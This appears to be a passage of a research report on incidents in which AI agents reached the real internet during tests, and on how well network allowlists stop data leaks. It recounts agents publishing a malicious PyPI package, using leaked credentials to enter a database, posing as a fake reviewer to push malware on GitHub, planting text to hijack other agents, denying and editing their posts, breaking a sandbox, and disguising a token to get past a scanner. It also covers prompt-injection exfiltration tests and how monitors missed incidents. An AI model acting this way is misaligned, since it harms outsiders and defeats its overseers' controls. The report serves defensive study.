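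In one run, Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI for the exercise's fictional company to install. Anthropic's longer account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), numbers the run's actions up to 1,881. The model reached the real internet at about action 30 and had settled on its plan by action 69, but it published nothing until about action 1,400. It spent most of the time in between trying to get a PyPI account, which required an email address that PyPI would accept. At one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number.

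The model eventually published three versions of the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One company's scanner exposed its access credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

The private data in this case therefore came from a stranger, not from Anthropic. Only the package left the sandbox. This shows that an agent can upload to a public registry, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would treat its operator's files.

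A short allowlist might have stopped this run even if it had included PyPI, because the model needed a public email service to sign up, and few allowlists for coding agents include one. The model had to sign up only because it started without an account. An agent that found a working publishing token, as the Shai-Hulud worm did on Postman's build system, could skip that step.

PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. Anthropic learned of it only because OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led it to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It started the review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. Anthropic doesn't date the PyPI run, but it was a pre-release test of a model that came out in June, so Anthropic had probably missed the incident for at least three weeks. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't detected anything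 either.

That review also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The incident was a break-in that dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had complete records of its agents' actions but overlooked the break-in for about seven months because nobody had searched the right records. After finding it, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had a Claude model examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

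The other incidents didn't involve posting to a code host or registry. In the one Anthropic considered most serious in July, four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's. They extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models there was no internet, realistic details are normal in such exercises, and Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, even though that was the correct year.

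By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed operational security and two faults in the models as well. The September assessment calls these faults biased reasoning (reading evidence selectively to justify one's actions) and recklessness (continuing a task even when this could do harm). Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what the model believed, because its only evidence was the model's own statements about its beliefs.

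The new interpretation came from experiments on the transcript. In one, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results the model had received, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only three cases, about 1 percent of its actions.

Some of that gap could have an innocent explanation. The original model had been told that there was no internet, while the copies saw each result without that context. Even a careful reasoner in the original model's position might have leaned towards thinking the environment was simulated.

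In a second experiment, Anthropic restarted the run just before the model committed to the upload and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the model went ahead with the upload about as often as before, in roughly 45 percent of reruns.

When Anthropic inserted a blunter line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued by the original route. In 22 percent of reruns, however, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

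Reminders about the limits of the task quickly became less effective. The model stopped in 90 percent of reruns when the latest message told it to deal only with the systems named in its task, but in 40 percent when that message was three turns old. A written rule meant to keep an agent off certain services can therefore weaken within minutes.

To test whether Mythos 5 knew that its actions might affect real systems, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked it. The model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88 percent of its answers soon after it committed to the upload, but almost never by the time it published the package. On this evidence, the model chose its plan knowing that it might harm outsiders, and later stopped admitting it. Tools for reading the model's internal state gave weak hints of unspoken doubts, which Anthropic considers inconclusive.

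The July explanation is incomplete rather than wrong. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. The model's faults explain what it did in the unsealed environments. In simulated versions of the incident, newer Claude models still did similar things, but less often.

Anthropic also became less optimistic about an internal research model, the newest of the three. In July, it had been encouraged that the model recognised that the company it was attacking was real and stopped. When Anthropic later restarted the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of attempts, so the original good behaviour may have been luck.

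### False identities on GitHub

The second case involved the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, which meant they didn't have to escape from anything to get online. It also switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Willison was surprised by the lack of any network sandboxing, but not at all surprised that the agents then attacked real targets.

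The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. Most of the 19 came from one long effort by a single agent.

That agent searched GitHub for projects related to its exercise and picked a real but unrelated one. It submitted a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) containing malicious code, then created a second account that posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the change. It also sent the maintainers emails and files under invented names, and planted text meant to hijack other people's coding agents.

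A maintainer still refused the code. Another GitHub user tested it in an isolated environment, which the agent was briefly able to access, and warned publicly that it was malware. When challenged, the agent denied everything and edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

More important for exfiltration, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them, much as OpenAI's agents had done on their package mirror. But GitHub, unlike the mirror, is a public code host of the kind that most allowlists permit, so a later run could collect data that an earlier one had posted there.

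The institute's report describes what the agents sent as code, messages and files for persuading or attacking people, and mentions no loss of the institute's own secrets. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. The institute's security team became suspicious on the morning of 28 July, when monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get past some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes, soon found the pull request, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

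The response was fast, but the alert depended on the agent's conspicuous use of Tor. Connections to GitHub were part of the job, and the institute doesn't report that any of them raised an alarm. An allowlist that included GitHub would have blocked the Tor connections. That might have prevented some of the agent's activity on GitHub, and the operator could have investigated the blocked attempts. An agent that already had a working GitHub account would have had less need of Tor and might not have triggered an alert.

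The test conditions probably encouraged the behaviour. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. The institute also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought this necessary. But some agents misbehaved even when their instructions were sufficient to solve the task as intended. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

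### Knowing the target was real

Mythos 5 again described the people it was attacking as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much that belief mattered. They work at the institute and studied the transcript separately from Anthropic, but shared findings with the company.

Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary to save space. The researchers took a summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Then they either let the agent continue, with another AI model faking its tools' responses, or asked it about the maintainer.

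With about four added facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16 facts, it still continued the attack in all 25 trials. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced that to three in 25, which suggests that a clear prohibition prevents attacks far more effectively than evidence from which the model has to draw its own conclusion. A prohibition that fails this often is still a poor security boundary.

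When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons that didn't support its answer. In 90 percent of responses, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a staged target, although many human developers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 types of bad argument, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had just been confused, some of its mistakes should have favoured the opposite conclusion.

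Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the assigned task, though they say this is difficult to analyse. They had no detailed information about how Anthropic had trained the model. They also relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour. But the experiments show a gap between the model's answers when asked and its behaviour when working, and the researchers found the same gap in several other models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

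Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed the PyPI incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. An agent that describes a theft as part of an exercise, whether or not it believes this, might get past such a monitor, or OpenAI's similar one, without hiding what it did.

### A research result posted against instructions

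The third case is the only one in which an agent got past working network restrictions to reach a public code host. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI was testing it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a significantly better training method.

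OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which say to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and opened the pull request. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

The conflicting instructions make the choice of destination look like a careless mistake, but they don't excuse the hour the model spent getting out. An agent working to defeat a barrier has good reason to think its operator doesn't want it on the other side. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so the model may have forgotten the rule about Slack, but the barrier was still there.

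OpenAI presents the case as a sandbox failure and doesn't describe the network rules in detail. If the rules included an allowlist, GitHub presumably wasn't on it. If GitHub had been permitted, as it is for most coding agents, the model would have needed only a GitHub account.

This is also the clearest of the three cases of exfiltration of something that belonged to the operator. The data was an unpublished research finding, short enough to explain in about a page. OpenAI says it closed the pull request quickly but does not say who noticed it or how long that took. Other contestants had already seen the method by then. Six later record submissions cite the pull request, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

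OpenAI gives a second example from the same model, this one involving a filter that inspects content. While the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, one of its requests was blocked because a scanner found an access token in it. The model disguised the token and tried again, telling the user in its comments that it was doing so to avoid the scanner. A proxy that decrypts traffic and searches it for known secrets could fail in the same way, since it has to recognise a secret to block it.

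After these episodes, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It later restored limited access with a new monitor that assesses the session as a whole instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour and missed only incidents OpenAI judged minor.

### METR's catalogue and the agents' motives

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the closest thing to a full count of such cases. It lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR collected them for a report on risks in February and March 2026 and adds new ones as it finds them. The list includes neither Anthropic's July cases nor the UK institute's, so the count is probably too low by now.

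The incidents come from three places:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of what models can do | 18 |
| Public documents (21 from Anthropic's reports on its models, 3 from an OpenAI blog post) | 24 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It found more than 100 dishonest solutions in its own tests but included only the most interesting. The 44 incidents are therefore a selection and can't be used to calculate a rate. Anthropic's large share may mean only that it publishes more. METR warns that it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies didn't catch or report.

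METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception. Twenty-five incidents involved both, and in five the agent did something that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident, had someone used it. The same is true of most of the later cases. Anthropic had the transcripts of the PyPI run all along, and the agent that edited its GitHub posts left a record of its reasoning with the institute.

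The catalogue has no separate score for exfiltration. OpenAI has since published notices about further incidents, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite one from 11 September on RubyGems, the package registry for the Ruby language.

Investigators did not find an agent stealing its operator's secrets for its own ends in any of the three cases here. Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task, and the UK institute concluded that its agents were trying to solve the challenge they had been set. OpenAI's model published the company's research because the contest's instructions asked for a submission. The signing key also left OpenAI's package mirror during agents' attempts to do well on tests.

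This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives, but the tests gave them little opportunity to show different ones. Anthropic runs its cyber tests on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, so an agent that wanted to steal its operator's secrets would have found few there.

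## Controlled tests of agents and of egress filters

An allowlist's protection depends on how often agents try to get around their limits and how well the filter handles each attempt. The 2026 incidents are too few and too varied to estimate a rate for either. Researchers have tested both in controlled experiments, mostly separately.

### Anthropic's simulated replications

After its models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic built simulated versions of the summer's incidents and ran eight of its released models through them. An AI model called the auditor writes the responses that tools, websites and people would give, so the tested model's actions affect no one outside the simulation.

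In the first scenario, a hacking exercise has no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. The second uses software engineering, data and operations tasks that a model can't complete without probing or breaking its sandbox. The third is a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, including a package server where other agents have left notes.

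| Model | Severely harmful act in hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The hacking figures come from 150 runs. Mythos 5 did far worse than the other models in the hacking exercises, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, yet it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking exercises. A model's rate in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in another. The sandbox column is the most relevant to a coding agent's operator because its tasks are closest to ordinary development work.

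These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the models couldn't complete the tasks within the rules and the auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in deployment. None of the three columns measures how often a model sent out its operator's private data.

Training seems to matter a lot. Anthropic also tested a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking (earning a reward through unintended shortcuts). That version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is also the main reason models try to leave their sandboxes, but it hasn't confirmed this. It now builds training tasks with a legitimate obstacle and rewards the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos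 5's final training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, but it now thinks leaving them out was a mistake.

### What makes a model stop

Anthropic also reran edited transcripts of the other incidents it had disclosed in July. As with Mythos 5, evidence that the target was real had little effect on Opus 4.7. It acted against the real company's site in about 69 percent of unedited reruns, and in 67 percent after Anthropic added a record showing that the business had existed for years. But a notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading rather than changing anything. A message from the operator forbidding access cut the rate to zero.

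Giving a model a way to stop also helped. Anthropic's internal research model had targeted strangers' systems when its own target shut down. Anthropic rewrote the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, and in every rerun it did so within four turns of finding the target gone. When the reruns started later, at the point where the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40 percent of them. An exit is therefore most useful if the agent knows about it from the start. The exit also has to work; in the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task but failed because the command was misconfigured.

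Newer models did better at some of the same decision points. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading its malicious package, Mythos 5 held back about 23 percent of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85 percent, and Opus 5 every time. But at the point where the research model began to attack its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back. These comparisons cover a single turn and start from another model's actions, so they are weak evidence about what the newer models would do if they controlled the whole run.

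Anthropic also checked whether auto mode, a feature of its coding product, would have stopped the attacks. Auto mode uses a classifier to review each proposed action and explains any refusal to the agent. It would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 percent of Opus 4.7's and 7 percent of the research model's. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking after a refusal, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was refused again. Anthropic saw simple changes of approach but no sophisticated attacks on the classifier.

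### Production prompts and ordinary work

OpenAI found a much larger effect from changing an agent's instructions and software. It measured how often a model compromised infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym, the test its agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, this rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with a released product's system prompt and surrounding software instead of the lighter prompts OpenAI uses to test research models. OpenAI names ChatGPT's software in one passage of its report and Codex's in another, and does not give the underlying rates or the number of runs.

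The value of a hundredfold drop depends on the starting rate. If half of all agents misbehaved before, one in 200 still would, so an operator running 10,000 agents would have about 50 that misbehave. The comparison also changed both the prompt and the software, so it doesn't show which mattered more. The prompt probably had some effect, since OpenAI writes Codex's prompts to encourage staying within bounds. However, instructions can lose their effect during a run, as Anthropic's reminders to Mythos 5 did within a few turns.

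Agents seem to make far fewer attempts during ordinary programming work. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested released coding agents in containers that could reach only the model provider and a mock service. Three agents met obstacles such as a service that refused their request but also had an older route marked "do not use", or an expired key next to a more powerful one. Dhuri turned off the vendors' permission prompts and placed a gate in front of the mock service to block and log forbidden requests.

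The agents tried to cross a boundary in five of the 90 steps behind the gate. All five attempts came from one agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, and the gate blocked every request. At least two of the five followed instructions that Dhuri had planted, so they are examples of hijacking rather than misalignment. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in seven of another 45 runs.

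These rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. Dhuri's tasks were small, each step was limited to 15 minutes, and no auditor was trying to provoke the agents. OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board when they had larger reasoning budgets, so a short test may miss behaviour that appears only after hours of failure.

Agents persist after connections are refused, even when their work is legitimate. In the tests behind the 205-host allowlist, Davidovich and colleagues found that the strict policy raised the share of runs that stopped early only from 2.4 to 2.7 percent. The proxy refused at least one connection in 500 of the 2,051 trials with complete records, and those trials averaged 10.5 refusals each. In 200 runs that the researchers read on two of the tasks, nearly all of the extra cost came from agents building workarounds, for example by compiling a tool from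 source. An operator who investigated every refused connection would therefore spend most of the time examining legitimate work. The study measured the cost of the restrictions but not how well they protected data.

### Whether simulated behaviour predicts real behaviour

A model's beliefs about its surroundings can bias a test in either direction. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave more than it would in deployment if it thinks the services are simulated. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better than it would elsewhere. In their simulated trials, models often discussed whether the services were real, and many took both views at different points in the same run.

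In every severely harmful run of Anthropic's hacking exercise, the model believed that at least part of the scenario was fake. In 76 percent of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 percent, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. These beliefs were correct, so the exercise can't show whether the model would have held back in a real environment. The PyPI incident suggests that it might not have, because Mythos 5 made the same claim there and was wrong. A model that is willing to do harm in a simulation can cause real damage if it mistakes a real environment for a simulated one.

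This problem may be less common in coding work. A company's private repository, with years of history and real employees' names, probably looks less like a simulation than a hacking exercise does.

Low rates in a simulation can also be misleading. None of Anthropic's released models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues found that nearly all the agents then active on OpenAI's message board joined the real attack. The two cases involved different models, and a few notes on a simulated server are much less persuasive than hundreds of active agents. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed how far Mythos 5 would go. None had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a hacking task that had no permitted solution.

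Researchers are trying to make tests harder for models to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that models show signs of suspecting a test roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real use. In its simulated deployments, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

Two other projects deal specifically with coding agents. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a simulator that revises its responses after criticism from a copy of the tested model, and software that imitates a real coding agent's surroundings. Using both worked better than using either alone. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a test environment for rerunning tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code. Rerunning them helps separate suspicion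 caused by the environment from suspicion the same task would also cause in real use.

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare behaviour. If an agent exfiltrated data in one in 100,000 jobs, researchers would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

### The *Silent Egress* experiments

Tests of filters avoid this difficulty by making the agent try to send data out. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on a small open model, with 7 billion parameters, to summarise a web page. They had planted hidden instructions in the page for the agent to send out a secret from its working context. They ran the test on their own machines with made-up secrets.

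The researchers counted a leak only when a request reached their collection server, whatever the agent wrote in its answer. This happened in 423 of 480 runs, or 88 percent. In 95 percent of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless, so someone who read only the answers would have missed nearly all the leaks. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

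They then compared defences on one of the most reliable versions of the attack, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Where it acts | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% |
| Instruction not to obey web content | Prompt | 67% |
| Markers around untrusted text | Prompt | 100% |
| Instruction and markers together | Prompt | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | Network | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | Network | 0% |
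| Either of two filters for secrets in requests | Request content | 0% |

The allowlist's perfect score is unsurprising, because the researchers chose a collection server that was clearly outside its four permitted domains. The agent tried to contact that server in all 30 runs, and the filter blocked it every time. This confirms that the filter has an important advantage over prompts, since it works even when the agent has accepted the planted instructions. But the experiment didn't test exfiltration to a permitted host, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use trusted sites to get around an allowlist.

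The results for the two content filters are harder to interpret. The agent never tried to send the secret with one filter in place, and it tried in only 23 percent of runs with the other. A filter that checks finished requests shouldn't affect how often the agent tries, so some of the apparent protection may come from how the researchers ran the experiment or counted attempts.

### Secrets sent to an approved service

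*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested the case that *Silent Egress* left out, in which some of a coding agent's ordinary tasks required it to upload a report to an approved service. In the attack runs, planted text contained instructions to send a secret to that service, send it to an unapproved one, or change a protected file. The researchers checked what each service had received instead of relying on the defences' logs.

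The table adds together their two main experiments, which had 410 runs in total:

| Defence | Attack runs in which the secret left (of 50) | Ordinary runs completed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 32 |
| Rule that checks the destination | 6 | 32 |
| Offline sandbox | 0 | 18 |
| Offline sandbox, with a separate program making approved uploads | 6 | 32 |
| The same, with a check for known secrets | 2 | 32 |

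Without defences, five of the 11 leaks went to the unapproved service and six to the approved one. The destination rule stopped only the leaks to the unapproved service. Taking the agent offline stopped all the leaks, but the agent could no longer deliver its reports. Restoring approved uploads let it finish its work but brought back the six leaks. Singh and Srinivasa conclude that authorizing a destination is not the same as authorizing the data sent to it.

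The check for known secrets missed two runs in which the secret appeared in a slightly different form from the one on record. Both runs used the same task, and the study relied on one local model and a small set of tasks that the researchers wrote. The counts are too small to give reliable rates, but they do show that a destination rule can let a secret through.

In a much smaller follow-up, the researchers specified the whole permitted message in advance. A strict version of this rule blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate reports because of harmless formatting differences. After each refusal, the agent wrongly claimed that it had published the report. A version that tolerated these differences let the legitimate reports through and still blocked the attacks.

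As with Lampson's bill, this approach works only if the operator can specify the output in advance.

Approved servers can also leak data without storing it. In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reported in October that the security startup AIR had found that data could leave Vercel Sandbox through an approved server that then contacted an attacker's server. AIR said Vercel needed time to work out a patch.

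### From hijacked agents to misaligned ones

*Silent Egress* and the tests by Singh and Srinivasa both used hijacked agents. Singh and Srinivasa say that their results don't address a model that subverts its controls on purpose. Some of the results still apply to misaligned agents, because a rule that checks only a request's destination works the same way whatever the agent's motive. Such a rule will let either kind of agent send a secret to an approved service, and will block either from connecting directly to an unlisted server.

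The leak rates don't carry over in this way. The 88 percent in *Silent Egress* measures how readily one small model obeys planted text. A more capable model might ignore such text and still send data out for reasons of its own. The control runs don't rule this out, because the researchers watched for requests to the attacker's server, which an agent acting on its own would have had no reason to contact.

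Prompt-level defences differ even more between the two cases. An instruction to ignore commands in web pages has no effect on an agent that isn't following such commands. A clear prohibition may help with a reckless agent that still respects its operator's wishes, as it did with Opus 4.7. It is much less likely to stop an agent that knows its operator would object and has decided to go ahead.

A filter that stops every attack in these tests might also be less effective against a misaligned agent. The researchers wrote the planted text before each run, and Singh and Srinivasa excluded attackers who adapt to the defences. A misaligned agent can change its approach after each blocked attempt, as OpenAI's long-running model did when a scanner blocked its access token.

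A more direct test would give a capable agent a dummy secret, instruct it to get the secret past an allowlist, and record everything that reached the permitted services. None of these experiments did that. Such a test would measure whether an agent could get data out, but an operator would still need other evidence of how often it would try.

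## What vendors claim for allowlists, and the narrower limits they add

Vendors' documentation shows how they intend their products to work and which weaknesses they admit. It is weaker evidence of how well those products protect data, because vendors seldom publish tests.

### Default access and admitted weaknesses

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has one set of defaults on a user's own machine and another on Anthropic's servers, which Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* covers. Docker's *Default security posture* describes sandboxes in which people can run agents from several vendors. They compare with OpenAI's and GitHub's cloud agents as follows:

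| Agent or sandbox | Network access by default | Weakness the vendor admits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's machine | Sandbox off; once it is on, a new domain normally needs approval | The sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary" |
| Claude Code in the cloud | Package registries, GitHub and cloud development tools | Traffic to connected outside tools doesn't pass through the list |
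| Codex in the cloud | None while the agent works | Turning access on can expose code and secrets |
| Copilot cloud agent | GitHub, plus a recommended list of registries and similar hosts | Sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall |
| Docker Sandboxes | None without a rule; the setup menu highlights a list of common developer sites | Broad domains give access to user-generated content |

GitHub adds that its firewall "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution".

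Even "no access" means different things in different products. Anthropic's cloud setting called "None" still lets the agent reach Anthropic's models and, through a separate proxy, GitHub. The strictest setting in Docker's *Local policy* blocks even the model provider until the user allows it. The same allowlist entry can also permit different domains. A rule for github.com covers every subdomain in GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* but only that exact name in Docker's sandboxes.

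Some of these defences cover only part of what an agent can do. Anthropic's sandbox restricts shell commands on a user's machine. The agent's web-fetching tool follows separate rules, and local servers that give the agent extra tools run with the user's full access. GitHub's firewall doesn't cover such servers either. If Anthropic's sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, and the agent can ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. Administrators can turn off both behaviours, but an operator who checked only the list of domains would miss them.

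Two of the vendors have become more cautious. Docker's earlier default permitted everything except private networks and similar internal addresses. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* stated that a hijacked agent "Cannot exfiltrate data to attacker-controlled servers". That claim was too strong, since the same version warned that code might use a permitted host to reach an unlisted one. The current version keeps only the warning. Docker still maintains that an agent can't change or bypass its rules because they run outside the sandbox. It is plausible that an agent can't change them, but Docker has warned that some techniques may bypass its filter through permitted domains.

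Docker tells users to allow only domains they trust with their data, but its own default list is looser. Docker acknowledges that some entries are broad wildcards, such as one for Google's APIs that covers many unrelated services. The list also includes all of Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's file-hosting service. *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), by the security company PromptArmor, advises against this sort of entry because any Azure customer, including an attacker, can register an address that matches it. A user who accepts the highlighted option therefore has to trim the list to follow Docker's advice.

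### Main defence, useful layer or no access at all

PromptArmor calls the allowlist "the primary defense" against an agent tricked into sending data out. The argument is that the theft will probably fail if the agent can't reach a server the attacker controls, even when the agent fully cooperates. The allowlist in *Silent Egress* stopped every such attempt. An allowlist works without detecting secrets or assessing the agent's intentions, and it works equally well against malware in a package.

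PromptArmor concedes the main exception, which is that an attacker can collect data through npm or GitHub because anyone with a free account can publish there. For a coding agent, these are often the allowlist entries that are hardest to do without.

Docker and GitHub take a second view, that the allowlist is one useful layer of defence. Docker relies mainly on a small virtual machine to separate the agent from the user's computer. *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI*, guidance from the University of Cambridge, which doesn't sell a sandbox, recommends starting with Docker's list of common developer sites and adding to it deliberately. On this view, even an imperfect list is useful because it limits the agent to a few services, and the operator can then concentrate on the agent's permissions at each one.

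This argument is stronger if the layers fail independently. Suppose two controls each miss one theft in ten. If their misses are unrelated, only one theft in 100 gets past both. But if both miss the same thefts because both allow traffic to GitHub, the second control stops no additional thefts. Some layers also protect something else. A virtual machine, for example, keeps an agent away from the user's other files but doesn't affect what the agent posts on a permitted site.

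The third view is that risky work should have no outside access. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that any approach with network egress "can still leak data the agent can read". Without egress, an operator doesn't have to recognise disguised data or predict which service the agent would misuse. The offline default for Codex in the cloud shows that this is practical for some coding work.

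Working offline hampers other tasks, though. Singh and Srinivasa's offline agent couldn't deliver its reports. Keeping an agent offline is also hard, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a server that was supposed to supply only packages. The connection to the model provider usually remains too, and someone eventually has to take the finished work out of the sandbox.

These views partly address different problems. The first is most convincing for a hijacked agent whose attacker needs a server of their own. The third makes most sense when the agent itself might be the adversary and the data is very valuable. For ordinary coding work the second seems right, provided another layer checks which account receives the data and what the agent sends, since a domain list can't check either.

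### Rules for requests, repositories and programs

OpenAI lets Codex users permit only requests that fetch information and block those that submit or change it. This closes most overt channels on a code host or registry, because posting a comment and publishing a package both submit data. It leaves covert channels such as timing, and the agent can still put data in the address it fetches. PromptArmor points out that some services accept form submissions through fetch requests. The main drawback is that the agent can't push its own work, so something outside the sandbox has to deliver it.

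OpenAI describes the option without giving test results. When it rebuilt its package mirror in July 2026, it used a looser rule that restricted the types of request agents could send, but agents were exchanging messages there again within three days. The new rules evidently still let agents create some entries, so this wasn't a test of a strictly read-only mirror.

A rule that limits the agent to particular repositories is less disruptive, because the agent can still push where it should. Anthropic's cloud service sends GitHub traffic through a dedicated proxy, which accepts pushes only to the session's current branch and API requests only for repositories that the user has attached. This stops the agent from openly sending data to a stranger's repository. The agent can still put data in its own commits, including their metadata, and outsiders can read those if the repository is public. The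 rule also makes some work less convenient for developers. For example, a setup script gets an error if it tries to download release files from an unattached repository.

GitHub and NVIDIA let operators write similar rules themselves. In NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, the default policy refuses a push until the user adds a rule for a specific repository. GitHub's *Network Permissions* explains how to permit only certain paths within a site, which requires decrypting the traffic. One of its examples contains a wildcard that appears to cover the issues of every repository on GitHub, which would leave a large overt channel open. The vendors describe all of these designs but report no attempts to defeat them.

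Another approach restricts which programs can use a host. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source sandbox, pairs each permitted destination with named programs, according to the company's *Which open-source agent sandbox enforces per-binary network allowlists to prevent data exfiltration?* (2026). If only the package installer may contact the registry, a stray script can't upload anything there. This narrows overt and covert channels for every other program, but the agent can still send data out through the permitted one. A version-control program that can push to the intended repository can usually push to others on the same host, unless another rule checks the path. The operator has to maintain a list of programs as well as a list of hosts.

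In Claude Code's automatic mode, each command can name the extra hosts it needs. A classifier reviews the command and its hosts together, and an approval lasts only while that command runs. This prevents a common problem with allowlists, where a host that was needed once stays on the list indefinitely. Neither NVIDIA nor Anthropic gives test results for these rules.

### Keys that an agent can use but not read

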